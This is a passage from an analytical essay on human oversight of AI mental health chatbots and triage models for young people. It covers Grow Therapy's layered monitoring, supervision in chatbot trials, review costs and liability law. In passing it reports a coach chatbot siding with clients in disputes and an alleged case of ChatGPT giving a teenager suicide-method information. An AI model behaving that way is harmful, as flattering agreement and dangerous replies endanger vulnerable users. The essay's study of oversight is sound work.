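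The surveys are not comparable, partly because they asked different questions. A girl who asked ChatGPT how to calm down before an exam would probably say yes in the American surveys, but she might not count that as mental health support if a school survey listed AI beside websites, counsellors and specialist services. The American surveys also asked about use at any time, and included people aged 18 to 21, who use chatbots most. The English pupils' average age was 14, and they came from schools that agreed to take part, mostly in Oxfordshire and Liverpool. A review cited in *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* found estimates ranging from 3% to 70% of AI users.

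The English school survey also complicates the argument from access. Of the 662 pupils who had used AI for support, 92.1% had also received other help, and 46.1% had used formal services. Only 52 had used AI alone. In the second American survey, use was higher among people who had recently talked to a doctor about their mental health. Many users of unsupervised chatbots are therefore already in contact with a professional who could ask about their chatbot use. The professional may have to raise the subject, because 63.3% of the American users had told nobody.

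But contact with a professional does not mean the help is enough. Nearly two-thirds of the English users wanted more support than they had. Pupils who had harmed themselves or often felt lonely were more likely to use AI, so pupils who use chatbots are at higher risk than their classmates.

### Supervising 350,000 conversations

The most detailed account of supervising a mental health chatbot on a large scale comes from Grow Therapy, an American company that connects patients with more than 25,000 licensed clinicians. Its clients can talk to an AI "coach" between therapy sessions. Scult, Havlik and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health*, describe how the company supervised about 350,000 of these conversations over ten months. They divide this human-on-the-loop arrangement into three layers.

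The first layer is design. Psychologists wrote the coach's instructions, which are to help clients practise skills and to refuse to diagnose, recommend medication or handle a crisis. The team tests each new version before release on simulated clients, one of whom asks for help with anxiety and gradually reveals that he is taking more medication than his doctor prescribed.

In the second layer, a separate language model checks every message during the conversation for signs of danger, such as suicidal thoughts, psychotic symptoms or violence by a partner. If the concern is serious, the software pauses the chat, shows a crisis line and alerts the client's therapist, who decides whether to restore access. Therapists can also read their clients' chats and switch the coach off.

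In the third layer, another model scores every conversation for qualities such as empathy and safety, and psychologists and social workers read some of the conversations. They start with safety events, then sample more heavily from conversations that scored badly or ran unusually long. They also read a random sample of conversations the software did not flag.

These clinicians found two faults. The safety model was sending people with panic-like symptoms to crisis services unnecessarily, so the team adjusted its thresholds. The coach was also taking clients' side in arguments with other people. The team traced this partly to how much of the earlier conversation the model was given, and shortened that history. Reading chats across many clients makes such patterns easier to spot than individual review does, since a therapist who read only her own clients' chats might have seen just one odd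 reply.

Scult and colleagues do not report what share of the conversations the clinicians read, or how often the random sample contained a danger that the safety model had overlooked, so it is unknown how much the clinicians missed. They also give no ages for the clients, so the paper is not evidence about teenagers. Three of the five authors are employees of the company, one advises it and one works with it on research.

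One figure in the paper gives a rough idea of how many poor conversations the quality scores can miss. Reviewers confirmed low quality about four times as often in flagged conversations as in unflagged ones. Suppose 20% of flagged conversations and 5% of unflagged ones are poor. If the software flags 20 conversations in every 1,000, it finds four poor ones and misses 49. It would have to flag a fifth of all conversations to find half of the poor ones. The separate safety model may do much better, but the paper has no comparable figure for it.

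Grow Therapy's arrangement also relies on each client having a therapist to receive the alerts. But the argument that chatbots widen access to care is mostly about young people who have no therapist. A clinic that offered a chatbot to people on its waiting list would need a clinician on duty to respond to alerts, including at night.

### What the reading would cost

If reading a conversation takes five minutes, reading all 350,000 takes about 29,000 hours. A clinician who reads for 30 hours a week manages about 1,300 hours in ten months, so the company would need 22 clinicians. If software flags 2% of the conversations and clinicians read only those, the work falls to about 580 hours, less than half of one full-time job. The hours saved could provide about 2,400 young people with 12 one-hour therapy sessions each.

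The drawback is that no professional sees the cases the filter misses. Suppose 1% of the conversations, or 3,500, contain something a professional should act on, and the filter catches 80% of these. The clinicians then see 2,800 of them among the 7,000 flagged conversations. The other 700 are among the 343,000 conversations that nobody reads.

Reviewers can use a random sample to estimate how many conversations were missed, but they won't find most of them that way. They would need another 167 hours to read 2,000 unflagged conversations, and would find about four of the 700. Finding four in 2,000 would be consistent with a total of anywhere from about 190 to 1,750 missed conversations.

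Reading every conversation would not find all 3,500 problems either. Volunteers in Wolfe and colleagues' image-search experiment missed 30% of targets when they were rare and 7% when they were common. If clinicians did the same, they would find 2,450 problems by reading every conversation and about 2,600 by reading only the flagged ones, in a fiftieth of the time. But if the filter caught less than about three-quarters of the problems, reading everything would find more. A service that wants to rely on a filter therefore has to know what share of problems it catches, particularly among young people.

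Scult and colleagues conclude that review of every output is not feasible at this scale. That is clearly true if someone must approve each reply before the client sees it, or if a small central team must read everything. It is less clear if therapists read their own clients' conversations. More than half of the company's clinicians have at least one client who uses the coach. Divided among 12,500 of them, 350,000 conversations come to 28 each over ten months, or about 14 minutes of reading a month.

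Some therapists would have much more to read than others, because more of their clients use the coach, and the company would have to pay for the reading. It would also come too late for an emergency on the same night. But a therapist who knows the client might notice a hint that the filter and a stranger would both miss, so a service should do this calculation before deciding that full reading is impossible.

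### Trials with closer supervision

*Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots* (Olisaeloka, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 21 chatbots and found that people monitored only a few of them while trial participants were using them. Therabot, which American researchers tested on adults with symptoms of depression, anxiety or eating disorders, had the strictest supervision. Clinicians supervised all its replies and had to step in 13 times, for instance when it gave inappropriate medical advice.

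The review calls this a human in the loop. But the clinicians' job included correcting what Therabot had told people, which suggests that participants saw at least some of the bad advice before clinicians corrected it. Whether the 13 cases count as harm depends on the definition. The review counts them as adverse events, while *Breaking Barriers in Student Mental Health Care*, a pilot study of another chatbot, describes the same trial as having none.

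Two trials in general medicine were about as strict. *Conversational Medical AI* (Lizée, Beaucoté and colleagues, 2024) tested a chatbot called Mo in the medical advice service of Alan, a French health insurer. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's AMIE, which interviewed patients before an urgent care appointment.

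| System | Participants | How professionals checked it | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therabot | Adults | Clinicians supervised every reply | 13 interventions |
| Mo | Adults, none over 67 | A GP rated each message within 15 minutes, then contacted the patient | GPs rated 45 of 1,265 messages poor and hid another 3 |
| AMIE | 100 adults | A physician watched every chat live | No chat had to be stopped |
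| Grow Therapy's coach | Ages not reported | Software checked every message, and clinicians read some conversations | Number of problems not reported |

None of these studies provides evidence about minors, and the two medical ones kept mental health problems away from the AI. Mo passed conversations with signs of mental distress to a human. The AMIE study excluded patients whose main complaint was about mental health, because nobody had validated the system for psychiatry.

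Mo's 15-minute rule also meant that many patients could have finished their conversation before a GP rated the first message, since the chatbot usually replied within seconds, patients answered in about a minute, and a completed conversation had about four messages from Mo. The main safeguard was the GP's contact with the patient afterwards. That works for a question about a rash, but a teenager in danger may have closed the app by then. Alan funded the study and employs most of its authors.

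The physicians who watched AMIE could have stopped a chat immediately. This was the closest these studies came to full protection, but it saved no professional time during the chat because each patient needed one physician's full attention. With only 100 chats, a problem that occurs in up to 3% of chats could also have gone unnoticed.

*User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot* describes a pilot of a lighter arrangement, in which software flagged possible risk and a clinician promptly reviewed every alert. The software flagged 8% of participants, which kept the number of alerts manageable, and no alert was serious enough to need a phone call. But the researchers had excluded people at higher risk, so a youth clinic should expect more alerts and more serious ones.

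### Do the chatbots help young people?

Lighter supervision is easier to justify if a tool has clear benefits. In the 12 trials that Orygen found up to April 2026, low-certainty evidence suggested that chatbots helped with depression and anxiety more than no treatment or a waiting list did. The benefit was unclear when chatbots were compared with activities that took similar time and attention but had no active treatment. It was also unclear in young people from clinical populations, the group that youth services treat.

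Of the five trials that reported on harm to participants, three recorded no adverse events. In the other two, events such as suicidal thoughts or emergency visits happened about as often in the comparison group, so the chatbot probably did not cause them. None of the 12 trials formally checked whether the chatbot's replies were safe, which is what a professional reviewer would check.

The trials can't show how much supervision a chatbot needs, because no clinician followed the conversations as they happened. Of the 13 chatbots tested, only one was fully generative, and seven chose from replies that people had written in advance. ChatGPT, the tool that young people told Orygen they were most likely to use, is fully generative. A service can check prewritten replies once, before release, and then has little reason to read each one, but it can't check generated replies in advance because they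 don't exist until a teenager writes something.

### Six experts on "always"

In *AI and Mental Health Care*, the American Academy of Arts and Sciences asked six experts, "Must there always be a human in the loop?" Arthur Kleinman, a psychiatrist and anthropologist, answered yes, arguing that AI can't evaluate its own workings without bias and that human experts from outside the system should assess its results. That is a good reason for independent evaluation, but experts could evaluate the system by reviewing a sample of cases. His argument therefore does not by itself support his stronger conclusion that AI should never operate independently of clinical judgement.

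Nicholas Jacobson, who led the development of Therabot, says a professional must review every output for now. He would base the level of oversight on the evidence that a particular tool is safe and effective, and he thinks no generative AI is ready to treat diagnosed conditions alone. His view carries some weight because he would benefit professionally from looser oversight.

Hank Greely, a law professor, answers "it depends". He would require a human until developers prove that care is at least as good without one. Even then, people would decide whether and how to use AI. Robert Levenson, a psychologist, wants researchers to test the question and compare how often terrible outcomes occur with chatbots and with human therapists. He adds that if software proves good at spotting suicide risk in recordings of therapy, patients may want an AI to check their therapist.

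Daniel Barron, a psychiatrist, would match the level of supervision to the task, with little for booking an appointment or giving standard advice on sleep and a lot for making a definitive diagnosis. Alison Darcy, who founded the chatbot company Woebot Health, lists minimum safeguards, including continued monitoring after release and, for young users, age checks and rules written for teenagers. She does not say whether a human must always be present.

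Except for Kleinman, those who answered directly could accept less review if the evidence were better. They mainly disagree about what to do until that evidence exists. Greely and Jacobson put the burden of proof on the people who promote AI. That is the more sensible default for youth care, because the trials so far have barely measured safety. Levenson's point still matters, since demanding that chatbots never fail would hold them to a standard that therapists do not meet.

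### Matching review to risk

Olisaeloka and colleagues think manual review of every interaction is unlikely to scale, and suggest software that sorts conversations by risk and sends the worrying ones to a person. They also want regulation to be proportionate to a tool's clinical risks. California's vetoed SB 903 would have moved slightly in this direction by exempting FDA-cleared chatbots from the requirement that a professional approve their therapeutic messages.

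A service that wants to match review to risk should ask how much harm a wrong output could do, whether anyone would notice in time to undo it, and how many outputs there are. A phone call can correct a wrong appointment reminder, but nobody can take back a letter that tells a girl's parents something she said in confidence. The table applies these questions to youth care.

| Output | Could a service review only a sample? | Reason |
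|---|---|---|
| Appointment reminders | Yes | Families notice most mistakes, and staff can correct them |
| Coping exercises from an approved library | Yes | Clinicians have checked the content in advance |
| Generated chatbot replies about everyday stress | Only with a tested safety filter and someone on duty | There are too many to approve, but any chat can turn serious |
| Screening results below the cut-off | Yes, with a regular random sample | Full review would take time from pupils who need an assessment |
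| Possible disclosures of self-harm or abuse | No | Delay can be dangerous, and an automatic response can do harm too |
| Draft clinical notes | No | The clinician was there and can spot omissions that later readers can't |
| Letters to parents or schools | No | Nobody can undo a breach of confidence |
| Triage categories and refused referrals | No | An ill child may wait for months, and the team already reads the form |
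| Diagnoses, treatment plans and discharge | No | Each needs information from the young person and a decision made with her |

The outputs that need individual review are mostly those a service produces in small numbers. A team with 30 referrals a week can spend ten minutes reading each one, for a total of five hours. The argument that review would limit access to care is strong for chat replies and screening results, which come in thousands, but weak for a letter to a girl's parents.

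AI-generated chat is the hardest case because nobody knows a conversation's risk in advance. A boy may start by asking about homework and later hint that his stepfather is a danger to him. So software has to decide which chats a person reviews. A service should test this filter before relying on it, using simulated conversations with 13-year-olds as well as adults, including some that only hint at danger.

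Risk depends on the person as well as the output. Suppose the clinic offers a chatbot to the 15-year-old girl while she waits for her appointment. One night she writes, "my friend saw my arm and now she's being weird". A filter that looks for direct statements could miss this, and if the clinic samples one unflagged chat in 50, probably nobody will read it. A psychologist who remembers the last line of her referral would ring her the next day. The clinic could tell her and the 19 other young people it is most worried about that a professional will read all their chats. If each of them has three conversations a week, the reading takes five hours a week.

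## Who is accountable when an automated conclusion shapes care?

Suppose the 15-year-old girl's referral goes onto the routine list and, five weeks later, she harms herself so badly that she loses some use of one hand. Her parents can ask the service why she had to wait, complain to the psychologist's regulator, sue for compensation, or blame him for what happened. People call all of these accountability, but each has its own test.

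### Four kinds of accountability

| Kind | What the family could get | What someone has to show | Could the software provide it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation | An honest account of why she waited | Nothing, since the family deserves one either way | Partly, because it can produce reasons |
| Professional discipline | A warning, restrictions on practice or the loss of a licence | That the professional fell well below the profession's standards | No, it has no licence |
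| Legal liability | Compensation | For negligence, that someone's carelessness caused the injury | No, it has no money and is not a legal person |
| Moral blame | Someone's acceptance that they did wrong | That the person could have known and done better | No, it doesn't understand what happened to her |

Bao and colleagues note that a language model's transcript shows what it did, but the reasons it gives may omit the findings that led to a decision. The duty to explain therefore falls on organisations. NHS trusts in England must tell families about serious safety incidents and apologise. In 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case about the credit-scoring company Dun & Bradstreet, that people subject to an automated decision can demand a clear explanation of how the system used their data.

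Supporters of human review often argue that a machine must not decide because it can't answer for its decisions. The fact sheet for SB 903, California's vetoed bill on AI in psychotherapy, said for example that AI "does not carry the legal or ethical responsibilities of a licensed professional", according to the California Board of Behavioral Sciences.

Someone can be held accountable for automated decisions without a professional making or approving each one. A pacemaker determines thousands of times a day whether to stimulate a patient's heart, and no cardiologist approves each beat. If it fails, the patient can sue the manufacturer and a regulator can order a recall. Liability requires a person or company that can pay, and discipline requires one with a licence or a product to lose.

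The need for an explanation is a better reason to have a human decide. If the girl's triage was fully automated, the service could truthfully tell her parents that the model gave her a low score and nobody read the form. A psychologist who had read it could tell them what he noticed and why he thought she was safe. But if he signed without reading it, her parents could question him and he could tell them nothing beyond the model's score.

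Having someone to blame is a poor reason by itself to require human review. If a psychologist signs every referral for that purpose, it helps the girl only if it also makes him more careful. It may do that if he has time to read the forms and the authority to change the category. The fact that a machine can't be held accountable is therefore a good reason to name a responsible person or organisation for every system, but reviewing each triage decision has to be justified by what the reviewer can find out and correct.

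### Can it happen that nobody is responsible?

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that learning machines can cause harm for which nobody can fairly be blamed. We normally hold people responsible only if they knew enough about what they were doing and had control over it. The maker of an ordinary machine can predict how it will behave. A learning system develops its own rules from data and may keep changing them during use, so neither its maker nor its operator can predict what it will do. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility can't close.

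The girl's triage model fits part of this description. No programmer wrote a rule to ignore a friend's worry, and the psychologist can't see how the model reached its rating of "low". But many clinical models stop learning before release, so the developer can test how they behave.

A service can also foresee that a model will make errors without foreseeing which ones. From published tests of such models, the service could have learned that this one would probably miss many young people at risk, though not that it would miss this girl. The service is responsible for taking that risk and for what it did to protect the young people with low scores.

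Other philosophers doubt that the gap is inevitable. Deborah Johnson, in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (2015), argued that whether it arises depends on choices people make while developing a technology, including whether they assign responsibility for it. Daniel Tigard went further in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), arguing that existing practices are flexible enough to hold people responsible in some form.

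By contrast, John Danaher argues in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022) that it can be good to let a machine make a few of the choices that leave a person feeling guilty whatever they do. Triage can involve such a choice, for instance when a team has ten appointments for twelve very ill children. A clinician might be relieved if software chose. But the two families left out could reasonably want to know who decided that ten appointments were enough, and managers would still be responsible for that decision.

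Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven asked what kind of control would prevent a gap. Their *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), which grew out of the debate about autonomous weapons, sets two conditions:

- **Tracking** means that the system responds to the reasons that matter to the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it.
- **Tracing** means that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do and accepts moral responsibility for its effects.

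A signature alone meets neither the tracking condition nor the tracing condition. If the model can't take a friend's worry into account, it fails to track a fact that any psychologist would care about. If nobody told the psychologist that the model performs badly for teenagers with sparse records, he doesn't understand it well enough to meet the tracing condition. A system could meet both conditions without a person approving each output, so the theory supports careful design more clearly than it supports universal review. The conditions are also hard to measure, and the only person who satisfies tracing could be an engineer whom the family will never meet.

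The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish was more concerned about blame falling on the wrong person. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she examined accidents including the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island and the crash of Air France Flight 447, and argued that blame tends to fall on the nearest human operator, even one who had little control over an automated system. She called such a person a moral crumple zone because they absorb blame and so protect the system and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

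A psychologist who has to sign 60 referrals an hour is in that position, because his name is on every one and he can't read them. The reply to Elish is that the nearest human sometimes did have control. In 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona, and the safety driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Investigators found that she had been looking at her phone, but also criticised Uber's safety culture. Prosecutors did not charge the company. The driver was at fault, but the company had failed too, so an inquiry into the girl's case should compare each party's share of the blame with how much that party could have changed.

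### What counts as reasonable care?

In a negligence case, the family must show that the professional owed the girl a duty of care, fell below the required standard, and so caused her injury. That standard is broadly what a reasonably competent professional would have done in the same situation. English courts ask whether a responsible body of professionals would have acted the same way, and whether that practice has a logical basis. American courts also rely heavily on what other professionals do, although the rules vary between states.

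This test works badly for AI advice because there is little settled practice to compare it with. In *Artificial intelligence in the psychologist's toolkit*, a paper built around an AI assistant for psychologists called Psypilot, Roca, Zangri and colleagues (2026) find broad agreement that clinicians remain responsible for clinical decisions. They leave open what "reasonable reliance on an algorithm" means and how clinicians should document it. Shumate and colleagues add that most US states have not said whether courts should treat mental health AI as a product, a clinical tool or a service.

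Lawyers also disagree about where the standard of care is heading. Price, Gerke and Cohen, in *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (2019), examined cases in which a physician follows or rejects a system's advice. They concluded that current law encourages physicians to stick to standard care, even when unusual advice from an AI would have been better for the patient. Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau, in *When AIs Outperform Doctors* (2019), expected the pressure to reverse if machines become clearly better at diagnosis. A doctor who does not use one could then be negligent, and hospitals may become reluctant to let doctors override the machine.

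Triage is easier to judge in one respect, because the Irish teams already read every referral and call the school or parents when the form leaves too much out. A psychologist who is also given a tool's score has no obvious excuse to do less. In England, if the girl had already harmed herself, a trust that let a "low risk" label decide how long she waited would also have to explain why it departed from NICE's guideline.

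### If the psychologist accepted a wrong "low risk"

In the first version of the case, the psychologist confirms the model's "routine" rating. After the girl's injury, it emerges that the friend had seen cuts on her arm and would have told anyone who asked.

The psychologist would have to say whether he read the last line of the form, and why he did not ring the school. If the software's log shows that he had the form open for 20 seconds, the model's low rating is a weak defence, because the warning was in front of him. If he had rung and the teacher knew nothing more, his decision could have been wrong but reasonable. His regulator could ask the same questions even if the girl had come to no harm, since signing forms unread is poor practice.

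The service would be asked how many referrals it expected the psychologist to handle in an hour, whether the screen showed "low" above the form, and whether anyone had tested the model on local teenagers. An employer normally has to pay for an employee's negligence at work, so the family would usually sue the service and would not need to prove that its managers were careless. The answers still matter to the psychologist, because a regulator that looks only at his 20 seconds may blame him for problems the service created.

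The developer would have to say what it knew. A sparse record can mean that a child is well or that nobody has looked, and a model that treats both alike will give some ill children low scores. If the developer had found this problem in testing and not told the clinic, the family would have a strong argument against it. In the United States, the developer might reply that its duty was only to warn the professional, who was then responsible for using the warning. Courts developed this rule, the learned intermediary doctrine, largely for prescription drugs, and it is uncertain how far it applies to software.

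Finally, a regional health authority or hospital group may have required the clinic to use the tool, perhaps to shorten waiting lists. It should have to show what evidence it relied on and whether it paid for the time review takes. It may have made the most important decision in the case, but it never dealt with the girl, so it could be harder to sue than anyone else.

Even if carelessness is clear, the family could lose on causation. In England, a claimant must generally show that proper care would more likely than not have prevented the injury. In *Gregg v Scott* (2005), the House of Lords refused to compensate a patient for a reduced chance of recovery. If an urgent appointment would have given the girl, say, a 40% chance of avoiding the injury, her claim would probably fail. Few treatments have been shown to prevent repeated self-harm in adolescents, so causation could be hard to prove.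 The family would still deserve an explanation, and the regulator could still act.

### If the psychologist overrode a correct "high risk"

In the second version, the model gives the girl a high score and suggests the category "urgent". The psychologist has seen many false alarms. He thinks the absences and poor sleep look like anxiety about school, so he changes the category to "routine". The girl is injured in the fifth week.

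The main question for him is what information he had that the model lacked. If he had spoken to the girl and her mother, and both had described a bullying problem that the school was dealing with, he would have had a good reason. If he only thought the score was probably wrong, he may have been right about the odds. But if only about one flag in 15 is correct, as in the largest American study, a psychologist who dismisses 15 of them will be wrong about once, and any lawsuit would come from that patient's family.

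The psychologist's override can be unreasonable even if he was probably right, because reasonable care also depends on how much effort a precaution takes. The American judge Learned Hand gave a formula for this in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947): a person is careless if they skip a precaution whose burden is less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. Fifteen calls of 20 minutes each take five hours and reach one young person who will harm herself. Most people would think that worth five hours, so a court could expect the psychologist to make the calls. Fifteen urgent assessments would take far longer and delay other patients, so it is less clear that he had to accept "urgent" each time.

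The service would have to show that it told staff how often the flags were right. It would also have to explain why one person could downgrade a high score alone, when the Allegheny County hotline required a supervisor's approval to do so for the highest scores. The developer would have less to answer for, since its model was correct in this case, but the family's lawyers could ask why the model sent so many false alarms that users stopped believing it. If a health authority had required the tool, it would have to say whether it had set any rule for overrides. If it had banned overrides, it would have taken over much of the psychologist's responsibility, including for the wrong scores.

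Everyone who investigates would also know how the case ended. In *Effect of Outcome on Physician Judgments of Appropriateness of Care* (1991), Caplan, Posner and Cheney asked 112 anaesthetists to judge the care in 21 cases. Some read a version in which the injury was temporary, and others read one in which it was permanent. The share who rated the same care as appropriate was 31 percentage points lower when the injury was permanent. Such hindsight is probably harder to resist when a correct warning was on the screen.

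### Whom jurors and the public blame

Experiments suggest that people would judge a clinician more harshly for overriding an AI than for accepting its conclusion. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025), Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues gave more than 1,300 American adults an invented lawsuit about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or lung cancer. About 73% sided with the patient when an AI had found the bleed, compared with half when the AI had missed it too. Participants blamed the radiologist less if they learned how often the AI was wrong.

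In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer asked 2,000 American adults about a physician whose treatment decision had harmed a patient. The physician was less likely to be found liable after accepting an AI's advice to give standard care than after rejecting it. When the AI recommended unusual care, rejecting its advice gave no similar protection.

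These findings give the psychologist a selfish reason to accept any conclusion the model produces. If he accepts it and misses a danger, he can point out that the model missed it too, but if he overrides a warning and is wrong, the warning becomes evidence against him. The participants read short stories online and did not deliberate as a jury would, so the effect could be smaller in a real trial.

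The public also tends to hold the clinician responsible. In *Public vs Physician Views of Liability for Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2021), Khullar, Casalino and colleagues found that 66% of the public and 57% of physicians thought a physician should be liable for an error in care that used AI. Only 33% of the public would hold the vendor liable, compared with 44% of physicians. This fits Elish's theory, though respondents may have thought the physician made the final decision. None of these studies concerned mental health care or young patients, and parents might be more likely to blame the service for a long wait than for a missed tumour.

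### How laws and bills divide responsibility

Lawmakers have proposed very different answers, but few have become law. Shumate and colleagues reviewed 143 state bills and found that only 16 dealt with malpractice or liability. States had enacted one of those 16 by May 2025.

| Provision | Who answers for harm | Status |
|---|---|---|
| California AB 316 | Anyone who developed, modified or used the AI, with no defence that it acted autonomously | Law since 1 January 2026 |
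| California AB 1979 | Clinics and physicians must take reasonable steps to protect independent judgement | Law from 1 January 2027 |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Developers, for defective software, without proof of carelessness | Law for products marketed after 9 December 2026 |
| California SB 903 | Professionals for clinical use, employers for deployment and instructions | Vetoed in September 2026 |
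| California AB 2575 | Developers and deployers, even if a professional failed to override | Vetoed in September 2026 |
| North Carolina HB 934 | Clinicians, with developers immune | Bill, not law in May 2025 |
| Oklahoma HB 1915 | No new rule on who pays, but developers must record overrides | Bill, not law in May 2025 |
| Rhode Island SB 358 | Strict liability, with a defence if the AI met the human standard | Bill, not law in May 2025 |

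California's AB 316 bars defendants who developed, modified or used AI from arguing that it "autonomously caused the harm", as set out in Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1714.46*. The state Assembly approved the final version 78–0, according to LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025). The law firm Baker Botts says the law moves accountability to the people and organisations behind the system.

AB 316 would not settle the girl's case, because a developer can still blame another person. The developer could argue that the psychologist reviewed the score and failed to override it, and that this failure was a superseding cause, meaning a later event so important that it ends the developer's liability.

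The June version of California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2575* (2026) would have barred anyone who developed, modified, selected or deployed a decision-support system from making that argument. An earlier version, which the California Assembly analysed, applied to anyone who had "used" the tool. The change put the emphasis on the organisations that choose and install these systems.

A jury could still have divided the fault. Suppose it set damages at $1 million and found the developer 20% responsible, the clinic 50% and the psychologist 30%. If each paid only its own share, the developer would owe $200,000, or nothing if its superseding-cause defence succeeded.

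California Nurses Association's *A.B. 2575* (2026), a fact sheet supporting the bill, argued for protecting clinicians who override AI and for holding developers and deployers responsible. The California Hospital Association objected that the bill would have prevented a hospital from acting against a worker who overrode the system "even when a patient is harmed". That overstates the June version, which banned punishment based solely on a worker overriding or relying on the system, and expressly kept the worker's duty to meet the standard of care. The objections from Governor Newsom that Holland & Knight report concerned the ban on retaliation, so the rule on developer and deployer liability might do better in a separate bill.

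SB 903 came closest to dividing responsibility by who controlled what. The July version required professionals to ensure that they and anyone they supervised used AI in a clinically appropriate way. An employer that required or authorised an AI tool had to ensure that its deployment complied with the law, and instruct staff accordingly. In the girl's case, the psychologist would have answered for how he read the referral, and the clinic for deploying the model.

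Enforcement would have been less even. The California Board of Behavioral Sciences can discipline its licensees, but it warned that nobody clearly had jurisdiction over employers. The AI complaints it lists from the past year also concern individual therapists, including one who used AI to write notes after a client had refused and another who accidentally pasted a client's identifying details into an AI tool. If only professionals have a regulator that can act, they will receive most of the discipline, whatever the statute says about employers.

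North Carolina's HB 934 would go furthest in the other direction by making developers immune and leaving liability with clinicians. One defense of this is that the clinician knows the patient and has the final say. Shumate and colleagues object that clinicians may not be able to foresee a system's failures, especially when an automatic update has introduced them. Although a psychologist can far more easily notice a friend's worry in a single referral, the developer can more easily discover that its model underrates everyone with a sparse record, and immunity removes an incentive to look for such errors.

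Under strict liability, the family would not need to prove carelessness. Rhode Island's SB 358 would impose strict liability for some harms, but would allow the defence that the model met the standard of care for humans who do the same job. Courts would therefore still hear much of the argument about reasonable care. The human standard may also be low, since English triage teams turned away more than half of the referred children who probably had an emotional disorder.

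The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, treats software, including AI, as a product. A developer can be liable for harm caused by a defect even if it was not careless, and that harm can include medically recognised psychological injury. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect or a causal link if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is likely to be true. Someone else's contribution to the harm does not reduce the developer's liability to the family, so in the girl's case, the psychologist's failure to override would not reduce what the developer owed.

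But the family would still have to show that the model was less safe than people are entitled to expect, and one wrong score among thousands may not be enough. A clinic's decision to give staff 20 seconds per form falls under national negligence law, not the directive. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make negligence claims about AI easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025.

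SB 503, one of California's new laws, may help families indirectly. According to Holland & Knight, it requires developers to give clinics a statement of a system's intended uses and foreseeable risks, and documentation of its training data and performance. Clinics must monitor the system's effects. If the developer of the girl's model had disclosed in that statement that nobody had tested it on under-16s, the developer would be easier to defend and the clinic much harder.

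### Override records as evidence

Oklahoma's HB 1915 would require developers to track and document when clinicians override AI recommendations. Shumate and colleagues warn that these records could become evidence in malpractice cases. They could help a psychologist who gave a reason for the override, such as "spoke to her mother and the school, no sign of self-harm", and hurt one who gave none.

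A log that contains only overrides would be unfair, because it would record a psychologist's decision only when he departed from the model. The experiments on jurors already give a cautious psychologist a reason to click "confirm", and such a log would add another. The bill would also have the developer, a likely defendant, keep the evidence about the clinician. A service should keep its own log of both overrides and confirmations, including what was on the screen, how long the psychologist had the referral open and whom he called. It should also record how often the model's flags are right, because jurors who know the error rate seem to judge an override less harshly.

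The log also needs the exact version of the model. If the developer has updated the software since the girl's referral, nobody may be able to reproduce her score. Roca and colleagues say that Psypilot logs relevant system events so that people can trace them later. Bao and colleagues built an emergency medicine system that allows a more direct check, because a reviewer can remove a piece of information and run the case again. When they removed two blood test results, the system's accuracy in patients with pancreatitis fell by 54 percentage points, which showed how heavily it relied on those tests. With a similar tool, an investigator could delete the line about the friend from the girl's referral and run it again to see whether that line had affected her score.

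If staff expect lawyers to read every reason they enter in a detailed log, they may write bland ones, and the service will learn less from its mistakes. US federal law keeps some safety analyses confidential when a provider prepares them for a registered patient safety organisation, but it does not protect the original medical record. A clinic could therefore keep short factual reasons in the record and discuss errors more frankly in a protected review.

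### What courts have decided so far

No published court decision appears to settle who is liable when AI-assisted triage, diagnosis or risk prediction harms a young mental health patient. The closest cases involve other software or other settings.

Mello and Guha, in *Understanding Liability Risk from Using Health Care Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2024), examined more than 800 American injury cases involving AI or ordinary software and found few that were directly relevant. One useful case is *Lowe v. Cerner* (2022), in which a hospital patient did not get the continuous oxygen monitoring his surgeon had intended. His family blamed the design of the hospital's ordering software, and a federal appeals court revived their claim against the company that made it. So a software company can still face a claim when a clinician contributed to the error.

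In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal rejected the idea that software can be responsible for itself. The airline's chatbot had given a customer wrong information about bereavement fares, and the airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. The tribunal ordered the airline to pay a small sum. The same reasoning would apply to a clinic that blamed its triage model.

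The cases about young people concern consumer chatbots that no clinician supervised. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, brought by the mother of a 14-year-old who died by suicide, a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims to proceed in May 2025. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided who was responsible. The parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager who died in 2025, allege that OpenAI's ChatGPT gave him information about suicide methods. *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that California has since named a law after him. The law requires operators of companion chatbots to assess risks and, in certain cases, notify parents if a child has threatened self-harm.

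The dispute closest to the girl's case is a complaint by the health workers' union to California's regulators about Kaiser Permanente's alleged use of an algorithm in mental health triage. The Los Angeles Times reported the complaint in August 2026. A finding against Kaiser would concern the organisation that chose the tool, whereas most existing rules on professional review concern the person who signs.
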